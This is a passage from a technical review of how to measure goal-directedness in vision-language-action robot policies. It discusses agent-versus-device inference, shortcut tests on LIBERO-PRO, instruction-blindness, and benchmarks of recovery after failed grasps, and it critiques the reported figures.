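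The method assumes that subtasks require less goal-directedness than the full task, so that a model shows its real ability in them. If a model measures a block carefully in isolation but carelessly in a longer task, it is plausibly making less effort in the longer task. But if a VLA policy grasps well from the arm's usual starting pose and poorly in the middle of a long task, it is at least as likely that its earlier errors have brought the arm to positions that no demonstration covered. The formula would count the poor grasps as a lack of goal-directedness unless the experimenter also started the subtask from those positions.

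### Agents and devices

A record of behavior may fit a goal quite well and fit a simple rule even better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore compare two kinds of description directly. A device description specifies which output follows which input. An agent description specifies what the system optimizes, and the actions follow from that. Both assign a probability to the observed behavior, and with even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

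$$P(\text{agent}\mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability of the behavior under all the agent descriptions and $M_d$ the average under all the device descriptions. Either average can give more weight to some descriptions than to others, for instance to the shorter ones.

They applied the comparison to a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and an agent took a best step toward its goal except for occasional mistakes. A device reacted only to the kind of square in front of it and its own last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. When the triangle ran in circles, a device was the better description by odds of hundreds of millions to one. A device was also the better description when the triangle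 followed the walls, although an observer might think it wanted to avoid them.

When a triangle went straight to a balloon, its path favored the hypothesis that it was an agent by about 940 to one. A much less efficient path, which took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, favored that hypothesis by nearly 100,000 to one. The triangle made many mistakes on the way, but the balloon was hard to reach, and a goal pursued with mistakes explained the long path better than simple reactions did. By this measure, a robot's clumsy recovery can be better evidence of a goal than a smooth first grasp.

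In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The device description scored higher when the analysis assumed a single fixed goal, but when Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent description scored clearly higher. An analysis of a robot that receives a new instruction halfway through an episode would also need to allow for a change of goal.

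A purely reactive system can count as an agent here. One of Orseau and colleagues' informal examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Describing how the network responds would mostly mean listing its many weights, whereas its goal of winning can be stated in a few words. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

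For the dropped cup, the result depends on which devices the experimenter thinks of. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent description is a policy that pursues a cup on the shelf but avoids pointless attempts. It retries with probability 0.9 when the cup is there and 0.1 when it is gone. Suppose also that the only device on the list is a habit of reaching again after a slip with probability 0.9, whether or not the cup is there. If the cup is there and the policy retries, the probability of an agent stays at 0.5, because both descriptions predicted the retry equally well. If the cup is gone and the policy carries on without retrying, the probability of an agent rises to 0.9.

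But suppose the experimenter adds a second device, given the same weight as the first, which reaches whenever it sees a cup and its hand is empty. This fresh-start explanation also predicts that the policy will carry on when there is no cup. The probability of an agent then never exceeds two thirds, however many such trials the experimenter runs, because the second device predicts all of them as well as the agent does. The experimenter can separate the two only with a situation where their predictions differ, such as one where a box blocks the direct path to the cup.

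Orseau and colleagues' experiments gave agents an advantage that would be hard to justify for a robot. Their devices used only the view one square ahead, while the calculation for agents used the layout of the whole grid. A VLA policy receives an image of the whole table, so a fair comparison would have to include devices that react to everything in the image, and some of these could also imitate a detour.

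### Applying the measures to a VLA policy

Nobody appears to have applied any of these three measures to a VLA policy. All three require the experimenter to name candidate goals, but their other requirements differ.

| Measure | Situations | What else it needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | The mix of situations in the test, which affects the score | The ability to run other policies in the same environment | Policies in a small grid |
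| Capability-relative measure | The full task and each subtask separately | Estimates of the relevant capabilities, and a random baseline | Language models stacking simulated blocks |
| Agent or device | Any recorded behavior in a known environment | A list of devices, and weights for all descriptions | Paths in a small grid |

*Requirements and published tests of the three measures.*

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that the most rigorous definitions are difficult to compute in realistic settings. For MEG, the difficulty is computing how the noisy optimizer behaves. One formula gives this behavior for a single choice, but for a whole episode the experimenter has to work out the value of every action at every step. With OpenVLA's 256 bins, each component of a motion can add at most ln 256, or about 5.5 nats, to the score at each step. This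 maximum grows with the length of the episode, reaching about 1,220 nats per component over 220 steps, so scores from episodes of different lengths are hardly comparable.

Xu and Rivera's own proposal avoids this calculation. They generated random decision problems with ten states and four actions, gave half of them policies that optimized some reward and the other half random policies, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state, which policies that optimized a reward rarely did. This clue could mislead on a robot, because an arm that has put the cup on the shelf should stay still.

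The most recent related study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also tests a language model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which had to navigate grids to a goal square. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that it wasn't relying on familiar layouts. A tabletop experiment could use the same check by mirroring the scene.

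They also placed a key in grids with no door to open. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of its attempts, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. In an earlier version of the task, where the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model reached the goal every time. Similarly, a robot might reach for a drawer handle even when the cup is in the open.

The most practical way to use MEG on a VLA policy is probably to reduce each episode to one or two choices that an observer can code from video, such as whether to retry or carry on. This makes the calculation easy, but MacDermott and colleagues caution that the score can change when the experimenter replaces a detailed variable with a yes-or-no one. Estimating the score precisely also takes many trials. If a policy retries in 18 of 20 trials, the best estimate of its score is 0.37 nats. But the 95 percent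 confidence interval for its retry rate runs from about 68 to 99 percent, which corresponds to scores from 0.07 to 0.63 nats.

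## Experiments that remove, replace or move the target before the robot starts

Before the episode begins, an experimenter can remove the cup from the table, replace it with a bowl or move it to the far end, and then give the usual instruction. If the arm still makes its usual motion, that motion was a stored response, because the cup's actual position played no part in it. If the hand goes to the cup's new position, the policy has some of the plasticity that Braithwaite and Nagel looked for.

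The policy's first camera image already shows the change, so the policy doesn't have to react partway through a motion, as it would if someone moved the target during an episode. The test is also less subtle than outcome devaluation, because the camera shows that the target is gone.

A robot may fail an episode only because it lacks skill, so the most informative experiments record where its hand goes as well as whether it completes the task.

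### LIBERO-PRO

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed LIBERO's scenes more than the benchmark's own starting states do. They began with demonstrations for the instruction to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm still went to where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the robot grasped the soup. When they left the scene unchanged but replaced the instruction with a string such as "xxx", the arm made nearly the same motion and reached for the salad dressing.

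Zhou and colleagues illustrate these cases with pictures and give no counts, which shows that such behavior occurs but not how often. They measured success rates for OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 episodes per task. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when the target was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, and π0.5 never succeeded beyond roughly 0.4 units. If these units are the simulator's meters, 0.2 units is 20 centimeters. When the objects in LIBERO-Goal were in new positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38 percent of episodes and the other two models in none.

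A success rate of zero can mean either that the gripper went to the object's old position or that it found the object and fumbled it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran LIBERO-PRO's position changes and also recorded where the gripper first closed. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 went to the right object first in 75.8 percent of episodes but completed the task in only 33.2 percent. It therefore found the target but failed afterwards in at least 42 percent of episodes.

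### Where the hand closes

Zhang and colleagues looked most closely at LIBERO-Object, where they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of their six policies closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but it reached the requested object in 42 of 200 episodes.

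Either the scene or the instruction could have triggered the return to the old position. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA), TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the target position from the scene's original task, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in the training scenes where it was the target, although it now stood somewhere else. This is called an instruction shortcut.

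They also varied the distance, using three objects from LIBERO-Goal and leaving the old positions empty:

| Policy | Under 20 cm | 20–30 cm | Over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 80 | 50 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 55 | 24 |

*Percentage of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the requested object, by how far the experimenters had moved it. The columns cover 40, 40 and 100 episodes per policy.*

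Of the six policies, π0.5 reaches its target over the widest range. In the middle column, it completed the task in 23 of 40 episodes but closed its gripper on the target first in only 22. So in at least one episode, it closed its gripper somewhere else first and still finished the task.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed scenes and instructions in 381 episodes with π0.5 and compared each motion with the demonstrated ones. The policy followed a familiar behavior, from either the original task or another task, in 69 percent of the episodes. It met the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27 percent, and its motion became incoherent in 4 percent. When the researchers shifted the target by 10 centimeters, the arm followed it. In nine further episodes, they swapped two objects and also shifted them. All nine times, the arm adjusted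 to the shifted position of the wrong object, which now stood near the familiar place.

In those nine episodes, the hand corrected its course using the camera image, so it wasn't replaying fixed coordinates. An observer who only shifted objects by 10 centimeters would have concluded that the policy was pursuing the soup. The swap shows that its target is better described as whatever object is near that location. This is the kind of underdetermination Okasha warned about, and one additional condition was enough to rule out one of the candidate goals.

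### Requests for objects that aren't there

Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, tested a real robot with the target removed. They put a single object on the table and asked the robot to place either that object or a different one in the bin. The objects were ketchup, mustard, a bag of coffee and a bottle of olive oil, and they ran 20 attempts for each pair of requested and shown objects. If the robot is asked for mustard and only ketchup is on the table, it should leave the ketchup alone. When the requested object was missing, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 mostly picked up the other object, often in more than 75 percent of attempts.

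Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate for any one pair. If a robot picks up the wrong object in 15 of 20 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 91 percent. But each policy had 240 chances to refrain across the 12 mismatched pairs, and the rates of picking up the wrong object were high for almost all of the pairs.

Vo and colleagues attribute the result partly to fine-tuning data that contains no requests for absent objects. A policy whose training data never shows a demonstrator keeping still is unlikely to keep still itself. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, note that some developers even delete the motionless moments from their demonstrations. In their experiment on LIBERO-Goal, they gave six policies an empty instruction in 200 episodes each, and every policy started moving in every episode.

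π0.5 completed one of the suite's ten tasks in 94 percent of the episodes, most often putting the bowl on the plate. SmolVLA almost always touched the stove first and rarely completed a task. A version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 that Jang and colleagues had fine-tuned completed some task in 63 percent of episodes with an empty instruction, and in 63.5 percent when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene.

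They then trained copies of the GR00T policy to hold still when the instruction was empty, vague or random letters. These copies never completed a task on such inputs. Given a well-formed request for an absent object, however, they still moved every time and completed some task in 66 to 70 percent of episodes. The training taught them to recognize unusable instructions but not to check whether the requested object was there. A policy that reaches for the wrong object in Vo and colleagues' test may therefore lack a learned way to decline. The behavior still counts against the hypothesis that it was pursuing "mustard in the bin", since picking up ketchup doesn't help get the mustard there.

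### Instruction-blindness

A policy is instruction-blind to the extent that it does the same thing whatever instruction it is given. The most direct way to measure how well an instruction-blind policy can score on a benchmark is to train one without instructions. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LangForce* with a policy built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, it succeeded in 44.6 percent of episodes, compared with 47.8 percent for a version trained with instructions.

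They repeated the experiment on LIBERO, where the drop was small on three suites and very large on LIBERO-Goal. In September 2026, Gao, Zhou and colleagues replicated the small drop in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* with a policy of the same design. Over three suites of 500 trials each, the policy succeeded on average in 92.3 percent of trials without instructions and 96.2 percent with them. These rates are within 1.1 points of Lian and colleagues' rates for the three suites where the drop was small, so the average evidently leaves out LIBERO-Goal.

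The difference between the suites has a simple explanation. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the policy has seen the image, can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image:

$$I(a;\ell\mid v)\;\le\; H(\ell\mid v)$$

If every scene in the training data comes with only one instruction, the right side is zero because the image alone determines the task. *LIBERO-Goal* uses the same scene for ten tasks, so if they are equally common, the right side is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A policy without instructions can do no better than guess among the ten, which would succeed about 10 percent of the time, and Lian and colleagues measured 9.8 percent.

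*APT* (2026) bounds how much a policy loses by ignoring the instruction, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the demonstrated action. If the uncertainty on the right side is at most $\epsilon$, the best policy without instructions has a loss at most $\epsilon$ higher than the best policy with them. When $\epsilon$ is small, training therefore barely penalizes a policy for ignoring the instruction. Chen and colleagues make the reverse argument for the instruction shortcut. If the soup always stands in the same place, the word "soup" determines the motion, and training barely penalizes a policy for not looking for the can.

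These arguments show that a policy can afford to ignore the instruction. Whether a policy trained with instructions actually does so is a separate matter, which requires changing the instruction at test time. Jiang and colleagues gave π0.5 and three other policies unrelated sentences and counted how often they still completed the original task:

| Suite | Qwen-based policy, trained with instructions | Qwen-based policy, trained without | π0.5, original instruction | π0.5, random sentence |
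|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 | 98.8 | 66.4 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 64.9 |
| LIBERO-10 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 92.4 | 78.6 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 | 98.0 | 11.7 |

*Success rates in percent. The first two columns of figures come from Lian and colleagues, the last two from Jiang and colleagues.*

π0.5 loses about a third of its successes on Spatial and Object, so it isn't completely instruction-blind. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports larger losses with the instruction "do something", which left π0.5 with an average of 46.9 percent across the four suites and π0 with 26.25 percent. On the other hand, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on LIBERO-Object with a blank instruction as with the real one.

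However, success can drop even if the policy wasn't using the meaning of the instruction. Jiang and colleagues also replaced only the nouns in the instruction with random ones. On LIBERO-Object, where the object's name distinguishes one task from another, π0.5 still completed the original task in 96.6 percent of episodes. The random sentences may have lowered success mainly because they were unlike anything in the training data. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), which stress-tested seven policies, similarly found that distracting text in the instruction nearly eliminated success for two of them.

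A better test gives the policy a valid instruction for something else. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a different visible object in LIBERO-Object, the policies still went to the usual one in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of attempts. On a real robot, π0.5 did so in 80.8 percent of attempts and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2 percent. But when Jang and colleagues gave two GR00T N1.7 policies the instruction for a different task in LIBERO-Goal, the policies completed the new task in 92 and 96 percent of episodes. Jang and colleagues cite Xie and Alanwar's finding that OpenVLA-OFT likewise follows swapped instructions in LIBERO-Goal but ignores them in LIBERO-Object.

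Policies of the same design follow instructions where the training data made instructions necessary and ignore them where it didn't, so instruction-blindness is not a fixed trait of an architecture. Instruction-blindness also doesn't show whether a policy pursues an end state. A policy that always fetches the soup, whatever the instruction, might still fetch it wherever it is placed on the table. The policy would then be pursuing a goal that the scene set and the user couldn't change.

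In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how a small policy responds when the image conflicts with the instruction. They trained it on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target", then ran 100 test cases per condition. The policy moved in the instructed direction 98 percent of the time with the matching image, 63 percent with no image, and 35 percent with an image from a movement in the opposite direction. The last rate is below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the conflicting image made the policy more likely to move against the instruction.

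Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy relies on visual shortcuts, but at least some of the cases may have another explanation. An image from a downward approach presumably shows the hand above its target. If the instruction is "move upward to approach the target", moving down disobeys the direction but still approaches the target. To exclude this explanation, the test would need instructions that name only a direction.

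### Poor perception or no pursuit of the target

A policy that reaches for an object's old position may have failed to find the object in the image. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly the tokens for the object's name attend to different parts of the image. In π0 and π0-FAST, this attention didn't follow a moved object, so these policies could have failed because they didn't find it. In π0.5, the attention did follow the object, but the hand still mostly went to the old position.

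To test whether π0.5 used this information at all, they blocked each of the two routes by which the instruction influences its motions. In the image route, image tokens can read the object's name, which helps pick out the object in the image, and the action head then reads the image tokens. In the direct route, the action head can read the instruction itself. A strict count excluded gripper closures that a shortcut could explain. By that count, the intact policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked.

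The same network thus contains a tendency to move toward the object and a usually stronger one to move toward its old position. In ordinary tests both lead to the same spot, because the object has not moved. Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the first tendency and suppressed the second while the policy was generating its motions, without retraining it. On LIBERO-Object with swapped positions, the share of episodes in which the hand went to the target rose from 22.0 to 52.6 percent, and task success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. The original policy reached the moved milk in none of 50 episodes, and the adjusted policy reached it in 46.

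The adjustment didn't help with the barbecue sauce, probably because the policy's attention hardly distinguished the sauce from other objects. Judging by behavior alone, the failures with the milk and the sauce would have looked the same. If a hand returns to an old position, an experimenter can conclude that a stored response controlled that motion, but not that the policy is incapable of going to the object.

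### Newer models and other training data

Nearly all of these policies were fine-tuned on LIBERO's own demonstrations, in which each object is in almost the same place every time. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists shortcuts as one of four faults that can invalidate a benchmark, and LIBERO failed several of the paper's checks. A policy with broader training might do better, but the problem extends beyond LIBERO, since *LangGap* (2026) cites a study of VLA training datasets in which fewer than 2 percent of the instructions were linguistically unique.

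Lian and colleagues got mixed results when they trained their policy on more varied data, two large collections of real robot demonstrations called BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable, though the first is more than 60 percent higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the training data, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while a policy of the same design with instructions succeeded in 55.2 percent of trials.

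Newer models do well on LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues' benchmark, which varies LIBERO in seven ways, from lighting to object layout. In the original tests, layout changes reduced OpenVLA's success from 76.5 to 31.6 percent and π0's from 94.2 to 70.4 percent. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 84.6 percent for π0.5 across all seven kinds of change. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.03 percent for ABot-M0 over 10,030 variants, without additional training on them.

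These totals are weak evidence that a policy follows its target, because most of the variants leave the target in place and some of the layout changes only add a few distracting objects. Zhang and colleagues ran the same policies on the layout part of LIBERO-Plus and on LIBERO-Object with swapped positions. OpenVLA-OFT moved the robot's hand to the right object in 87.7 percent of episodes on the first and 0.2 percent on the second. π0.5 did so in 94.5 and 22.0 percent.

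Changing the training data produced the clearest improvement. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different motions in visibly different scenes, so the instruction alone no longer determines where to reach. They also trained on each demonstration together with its counterpart. On LIBERO-PRO's swapped positions, π0.5's average success rose from 36 to 59 percent. On a real robot arm, with 400 demonstrations for each policy, success at positions absent from the training data rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40. A policy that had only memorized fixed positions could not have done this, although the trained policy may have interpolated between nearby positions in its demonstrations.

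## Experiments on retrying after the robot's own failures

A robot that can pick up a cup in an unfamiliar place may still fail to pick up a cup it has just dropped. A policy that only starts the task over or copies recoveries from its demonstrations should pick up the dropped cup when the scene resembles an ordinary start or a failure shown in those demonstrations. A policy that aims to get the cup onto the shelf should also recover in other cases, by changing its grasp when the old one no longer works.

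### A benchmark built from real failures

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, collected 2,178 failure scenes by letting six policies attempt LIBERO's 130 tasks. They did not disturb these runs, so every failure was the policy's own. A vision-language model watched the videos and marked when each failure began, and the researchers retrieved the matching simulator states. Four people experienced in operating robots by remote control then checked the model's labels. Each scene has one of four levels, according to the least that a robot must do to get back on course:

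| Level | What the robot must do | Example with the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retry | Repeat the same action | The hand closed beside the cup, which hasn't moved |
| 2. Adapt | Change the grasp, approach or timing | The cup has rolled a little but is still easy to reach |
| 3. Restore the object | Put the object back into a usable state first | The cup is upside down and has to be turned over |
| 4. Clear the environment | Move something else out of the way | A bowl now blocks the way to the cup |

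*The four levels of LIBERO-Recover, with invented examples.*

The researchers test a policy by starting it in a saved scene, after software shifts loose objects by up to two centimeters and sets the gripper either open or fully closed. The policy gets the original instruction and 520 steps (26 seconds) to finish. It makes five attempts at each scene with each gripper setting. The main metric, the recovery success rate, is the share of attempts that complete the original task.

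The policy under test has not acted in the scene before, and a different policy may have caused the failure. This hardly matters for a policy that sees only the current image. The benchmark is therefore close to a direct test of the fresh-start explanation, since it measures how such a policy acts when shown the scene after a failure.

### Recovery by level

Liu and colleagues report these rates for π0:

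| Suite | Retry | Adapt | Restore the object | Clear the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 40.8 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 6.0 |
| Object | 56.4 | 41.9 | 24.6 | 8.4 |
| Goal | 50.6 | 21.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| LIBERO-100 | 39.4 | 20.6 | 10.1 | 0.0 |

*Recovery success rate of π0 in percent. LIBERO-100 combines LIBERO-90 and LIBERO-10.*

All six policies scored lower at the fourth level than at the first in every suite, and none recovered at the fourth level of LIBERO-100. Between those levels, the decline was less consistent than the paper describes. On LIBERO-100, for example, GR00T N1.5 recovered in 14.3 percent of attempts at the first level, 20.6 percent at the second and 17.6 percent at the third.

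Success at the first level is weak evidence of a goal, since a policy can succeed by repeating the same action. The second level is more informative because the policy has to adapt its motion to a changed object, which is a small case of plasticity. π0 succeeded at this level in 11 to 42 percent of attempts.

The success rates at the first level are lower than the fresh-start explanation would predict. GR00T N1.5 completes 92 percent of ordinary episodes in LIBERO-Spatial but only 7.4 percent of attempts at the first level, although the object is more or less where it should be. Evidently the policy often doesn't treat the scene after a missed grasp as a new start. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because difficult tasks produce more failures and so supply more of the scenes, and because half of the attempts start with a closed gripper, which ordinary episodes rarely do. An experimenter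 could separate these influences by starting the same scenes with the arm in its resting pose.

The rows for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT match in seven of 16 cells, including all four on LIBERO-100, and the paper doesn't explain why. One of the seven is a zero that all six policies share. On LIBERO-Object, the two cells that don't match differ by half a point, in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the policies in a common framework, which may partly explain the similarity. Their versions of π0 and OpenVLA-OFT use the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and were trained on the same demonstrations and tested on the same scenes. But they have different action heads and trained for different numbers of steps, so agreement to a tenth of a point in so many cells would still be odd. There could also be an error in the table. Until someone reruns the test, the two rows shouldn't count as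 independent evidence.

These rates were also measured on rebuilt versions of the policies. The published π0 uses a different vision-language model and might recover more or less often.

### Decline after a failure

The benchmark's second metric, recovery degradation, compares success before and after the failure:

$$RD = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{post}}}{M_{\text{pre}}}$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a policy succeeds in 40 percent of attempts before the failure and 10 percent after it, the degradation is 75 percent. Averaged over the policies, success fell from 15.0 to 6.7 percent on Spatial, from 38.3 to 5.0 on Object, from 35.5 to 4.0 on Goal and from 26.2 to 0.3 on LIBERO-100. Even the rates before the failure are far below those of ordinary episodes. Some of these runs were probably going wrong before the vision-language model could see it.

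Success also fell further between the failure and the period after it. Liu and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts push the scene further from anything in the training data. In one example, a carton of orange juice and a moka pot have tipped over, and the policy keeps reaching for them as though they were upright. After several misses, the gripper strays farther from its target. In another example, the researchers saved a stacking run every 20 steps and restarted the policy from each saved state. It completed the task only from the first two.

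These examples undermine the assumption that attempts are independent, which the earlier calculation of performance relative to capability relied on. Retrying with the same grasp can leave the robot worse off than waiting.

The third metric, recovery consistency, is one minus the standard deviation of the recovery rates across tasks. Two policies built on video-prediction models score highest, Wan2-Policy at 0.87 and Cosmos-Predict2-Policy at 0.88. Liu and colleagues suspect that learning to predict the effects of actions helps these policies cope with unexpected states. But they acknowledge in their appendix that a policy that fails on nearly every task is also consistent. Averaged over the 16 cells, Cosmos-Predict2-Policy recovers in about 10 percent of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in about 24 percent, so low recovery rates may explain much of the consistency.

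### Chunk size, earlier images and recovery demonstrations

Policies recovered less often in all four suites as the number of motions executed per chunk rose from 4 to 32. At 20 motions a second, a policy that executes 4 per chunk gets a new image every 0.2 seconds and has 130 chances to correct itself within the limit. A policy that executes 32 gets a new image only every 1.6 seconds and makes 17 predictions.

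The size of the effect is uncertain because the description of the experiment is inconsistent. Liu and colleagues write that they varied only the number of motions executed, but also that every policy predicts eight motions at a time, and a policy can't execute 32 motions from a prediction of eight. If they trained separate versions for the longer chunks, differences in training may have contributed to the effect. Its direction is plausible in any case, and shows that recovery depends on fresh images. This doesn't favor any of the three explanations, because a goal, a fresh start and a copied recovery all require fresh images. Comparisons between two policies do need to use the same chunk size, because otherwise the policy that receives new images more often will seem more persistent.

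Liu and colleagues also gave two policies earlier images so the policies could compare the current scene with how it had looked before. These images were the task's initial frame according to the main text, but the eight frames before the current one according to the appendix. The average recovery rate rose from 17.8 to 18.9 percent for GR00T N1.5, and to 26.8 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. The paper gives OpenVLA-OFT's original rate as 20.8 percent, but the four suite results in its table average 23.0 percent, which makes the gain 3.8 points instead of 6.

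Even this may be too generous to the earlier images. According to the appendix, the policies that received them had also trained on demonstrations of recovery. The right comparison is then with policies that had the same training and no earlier images:

| Policy | Original | Recovery training | Recovery training and earlier images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 17.8 | 21.2 | 18.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0 | 25.4 | 26.8 |

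*Recovery success rate in percent, averaged over four suites.*

By this comparison, the earlier images helped one policy slightly and hurt the other.

For the demonstrations in the middle column, four people steered the robot out of 413 failure scenes, none of which appear in the test. These demonstrations made up about 40 percent of the training images. Almost all of GR00T N1.5's gains were on Spatial, where its rate rose from 5.7 to 11.6 percent, and on LIBERO-100. The copied-recovery explanation predicts these gains.

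The same training made little difference on ordinary LIBERO episodes. GR00T N1.5's success rate went from 86.5 to 87.2 percent, and OpenVLA-OFT's went from 97.1 to 96.6 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that recovery training fails to transfer to the errors a policy makes in normal operation, but a large gain was unlikely even with full transfer. GR00T N1.5 failed in 13.5 of every 100 ordinary episodes before the training, which raised its recovery rate in the benchmark by 3.4 percentage points. If it recovered from ordinary failures at the benchmark rates, it would complete about 0.5 more episodes per 100, and it actually completed 0.7 more. GR00T N1.5's result therefore fits full transfer of a very small improvement just as well as no transfer. OpenVLA-OFT had only 2.9 failures per 100 episodes left to correct.

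### Carrying nothing to the goal

In one of the failures that Liu and colleagues collected, the robot misses a black bowl and then moves its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. *FoRe* (Peng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Many policies receive the arm's joint positions along with the image. In successful demonstrations, an arm rising with its gripper closed is always holding the object, so the policy can learn to continue the task whenever the arm is in that position, without checking what is in the gripper.

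Training barely penalizes a policy for ignoring whether the robot is holding anything, just as it barely penalizes ignoring an instruction that the image makes redundant. Removing the joint positions from the input may not help, since the camera image also shows the raised arm.

Peng and colleagues say only that this reliance on joint positions "potentially" explains the failure. They and Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, also raise the possibility that policies fail to retry because demonstrations without failures contain no examples of going back. The two causes should lead to different behavior, though neither paper distinguishes between them. A policy that ignores its empty hand should carry on as though nothing had happened, whereas one that detects the loss but was never trained on a retry might hesitate or move incoherently.

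FoRe avoids the problem by splitting the task. One policy learns only to approach and grasp, and a second learns only to carry and place. A third starts as a copy of the first, and RL fine-tuning then trains it to grasp from the poses an arm would have after a miss. A controller monitors a force sensor and switches to the third policy if the measured force drops to almost nothing when the gripper is supposed to be holding something.

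On a version of LIBERO with a suction gripper, Peng and colleagues' system raised the success rate of a small policy called VLA-Adapter from 69.2 to 87.6 percent. On a real arm, VLA-Adapter's success rate rose from 26.7 to 51.7 percent and π0.5's from 48.3 to 70.0 percent. Disabling retries but keeping the rest of the system lowered the simulated success rate from 87.6 to 76.2 percent. When the original policy handled retries without further training, the rate was 82.4 percent. More than half of the gain from retrying therefore came from a policy trained only on ordinary first grasps, which could often pick up the object once it was prompted to go back.

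FoRe decides to retry when a force reading crosses a threshold. In Orseau and colleagues' terms, this decision is a simple device, and it can be explained without a goal such as getting the cup onto the shelf. Since the system still returns reliably for dropped objects, a high retry rate alone can't favor a goal explanation.

Another of their tests removed the controller's check of whether the gripper is still supposed to be holding the object. Without this check, the controller can't distinguish a dropped object from one the robot has deliberately put down, so it may start a needless retry after a successful placement. In the suite with varied goals, success fell from 95.2 to 82.8 percent.

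### Moving the arm back

If an unfamiliar arm pose prevents recovery, moving the arm back should help even if the policy stays the same. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) tested this with three policies. The researchers trained a small additional network to predict from a policy's internal activity whether the episode would fail. When it predicted failure, a controller moved the arm back along its recent path and then returned control to the unchanged policy.

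On LIBERO-10, the retreat cut the number of failed episodes by 19 percent for SmolVLA, 30 percent for π0.5 and 48 percent for π0-FAST. It counted toward the time limit, so the gain didn't come from extra time. Only the arm goes back to roughly where it was, while a dropped cup stays where it fell. The result supports a version of the fresh-start explanation in which the policy can make a good second attempt, but mostly from a familiar pose. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the scene may have changed in the meantime and the policy may sample different motions on its second attempt. Landeg and Tambe didn't separate these influences. A control that pauses the arm for as long as a retreat takes would help separate them.

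With π0.5, the additional network flagged 80 percent of failing episodes and raised false alarms in 2 percent of successful ones. The policy's internal activity therefore contains signs of failure that the policy doesn't use to change its behavior. Some of these signs may only identify the tasks that fail most often.

Doubling the time limit on LIBERO-10 did little by comparison, raising success by only 2.3 to 3.7 points across the three policies. But a gain of that size is a larger share of failures for a policy that rarely fails. With the doubled limit, SmolVLA still failed in 39 percent of episodes, so the extra time can have rescued at most about 9 percent of its failures. π0.5 failed in only 5.3 percent, so even a 2.3-point gain would be about 30 percent of its failures. A policy that is already good may therefore recover from many of its few mistakes when given more time.

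### Recoveries on a low-cost robot

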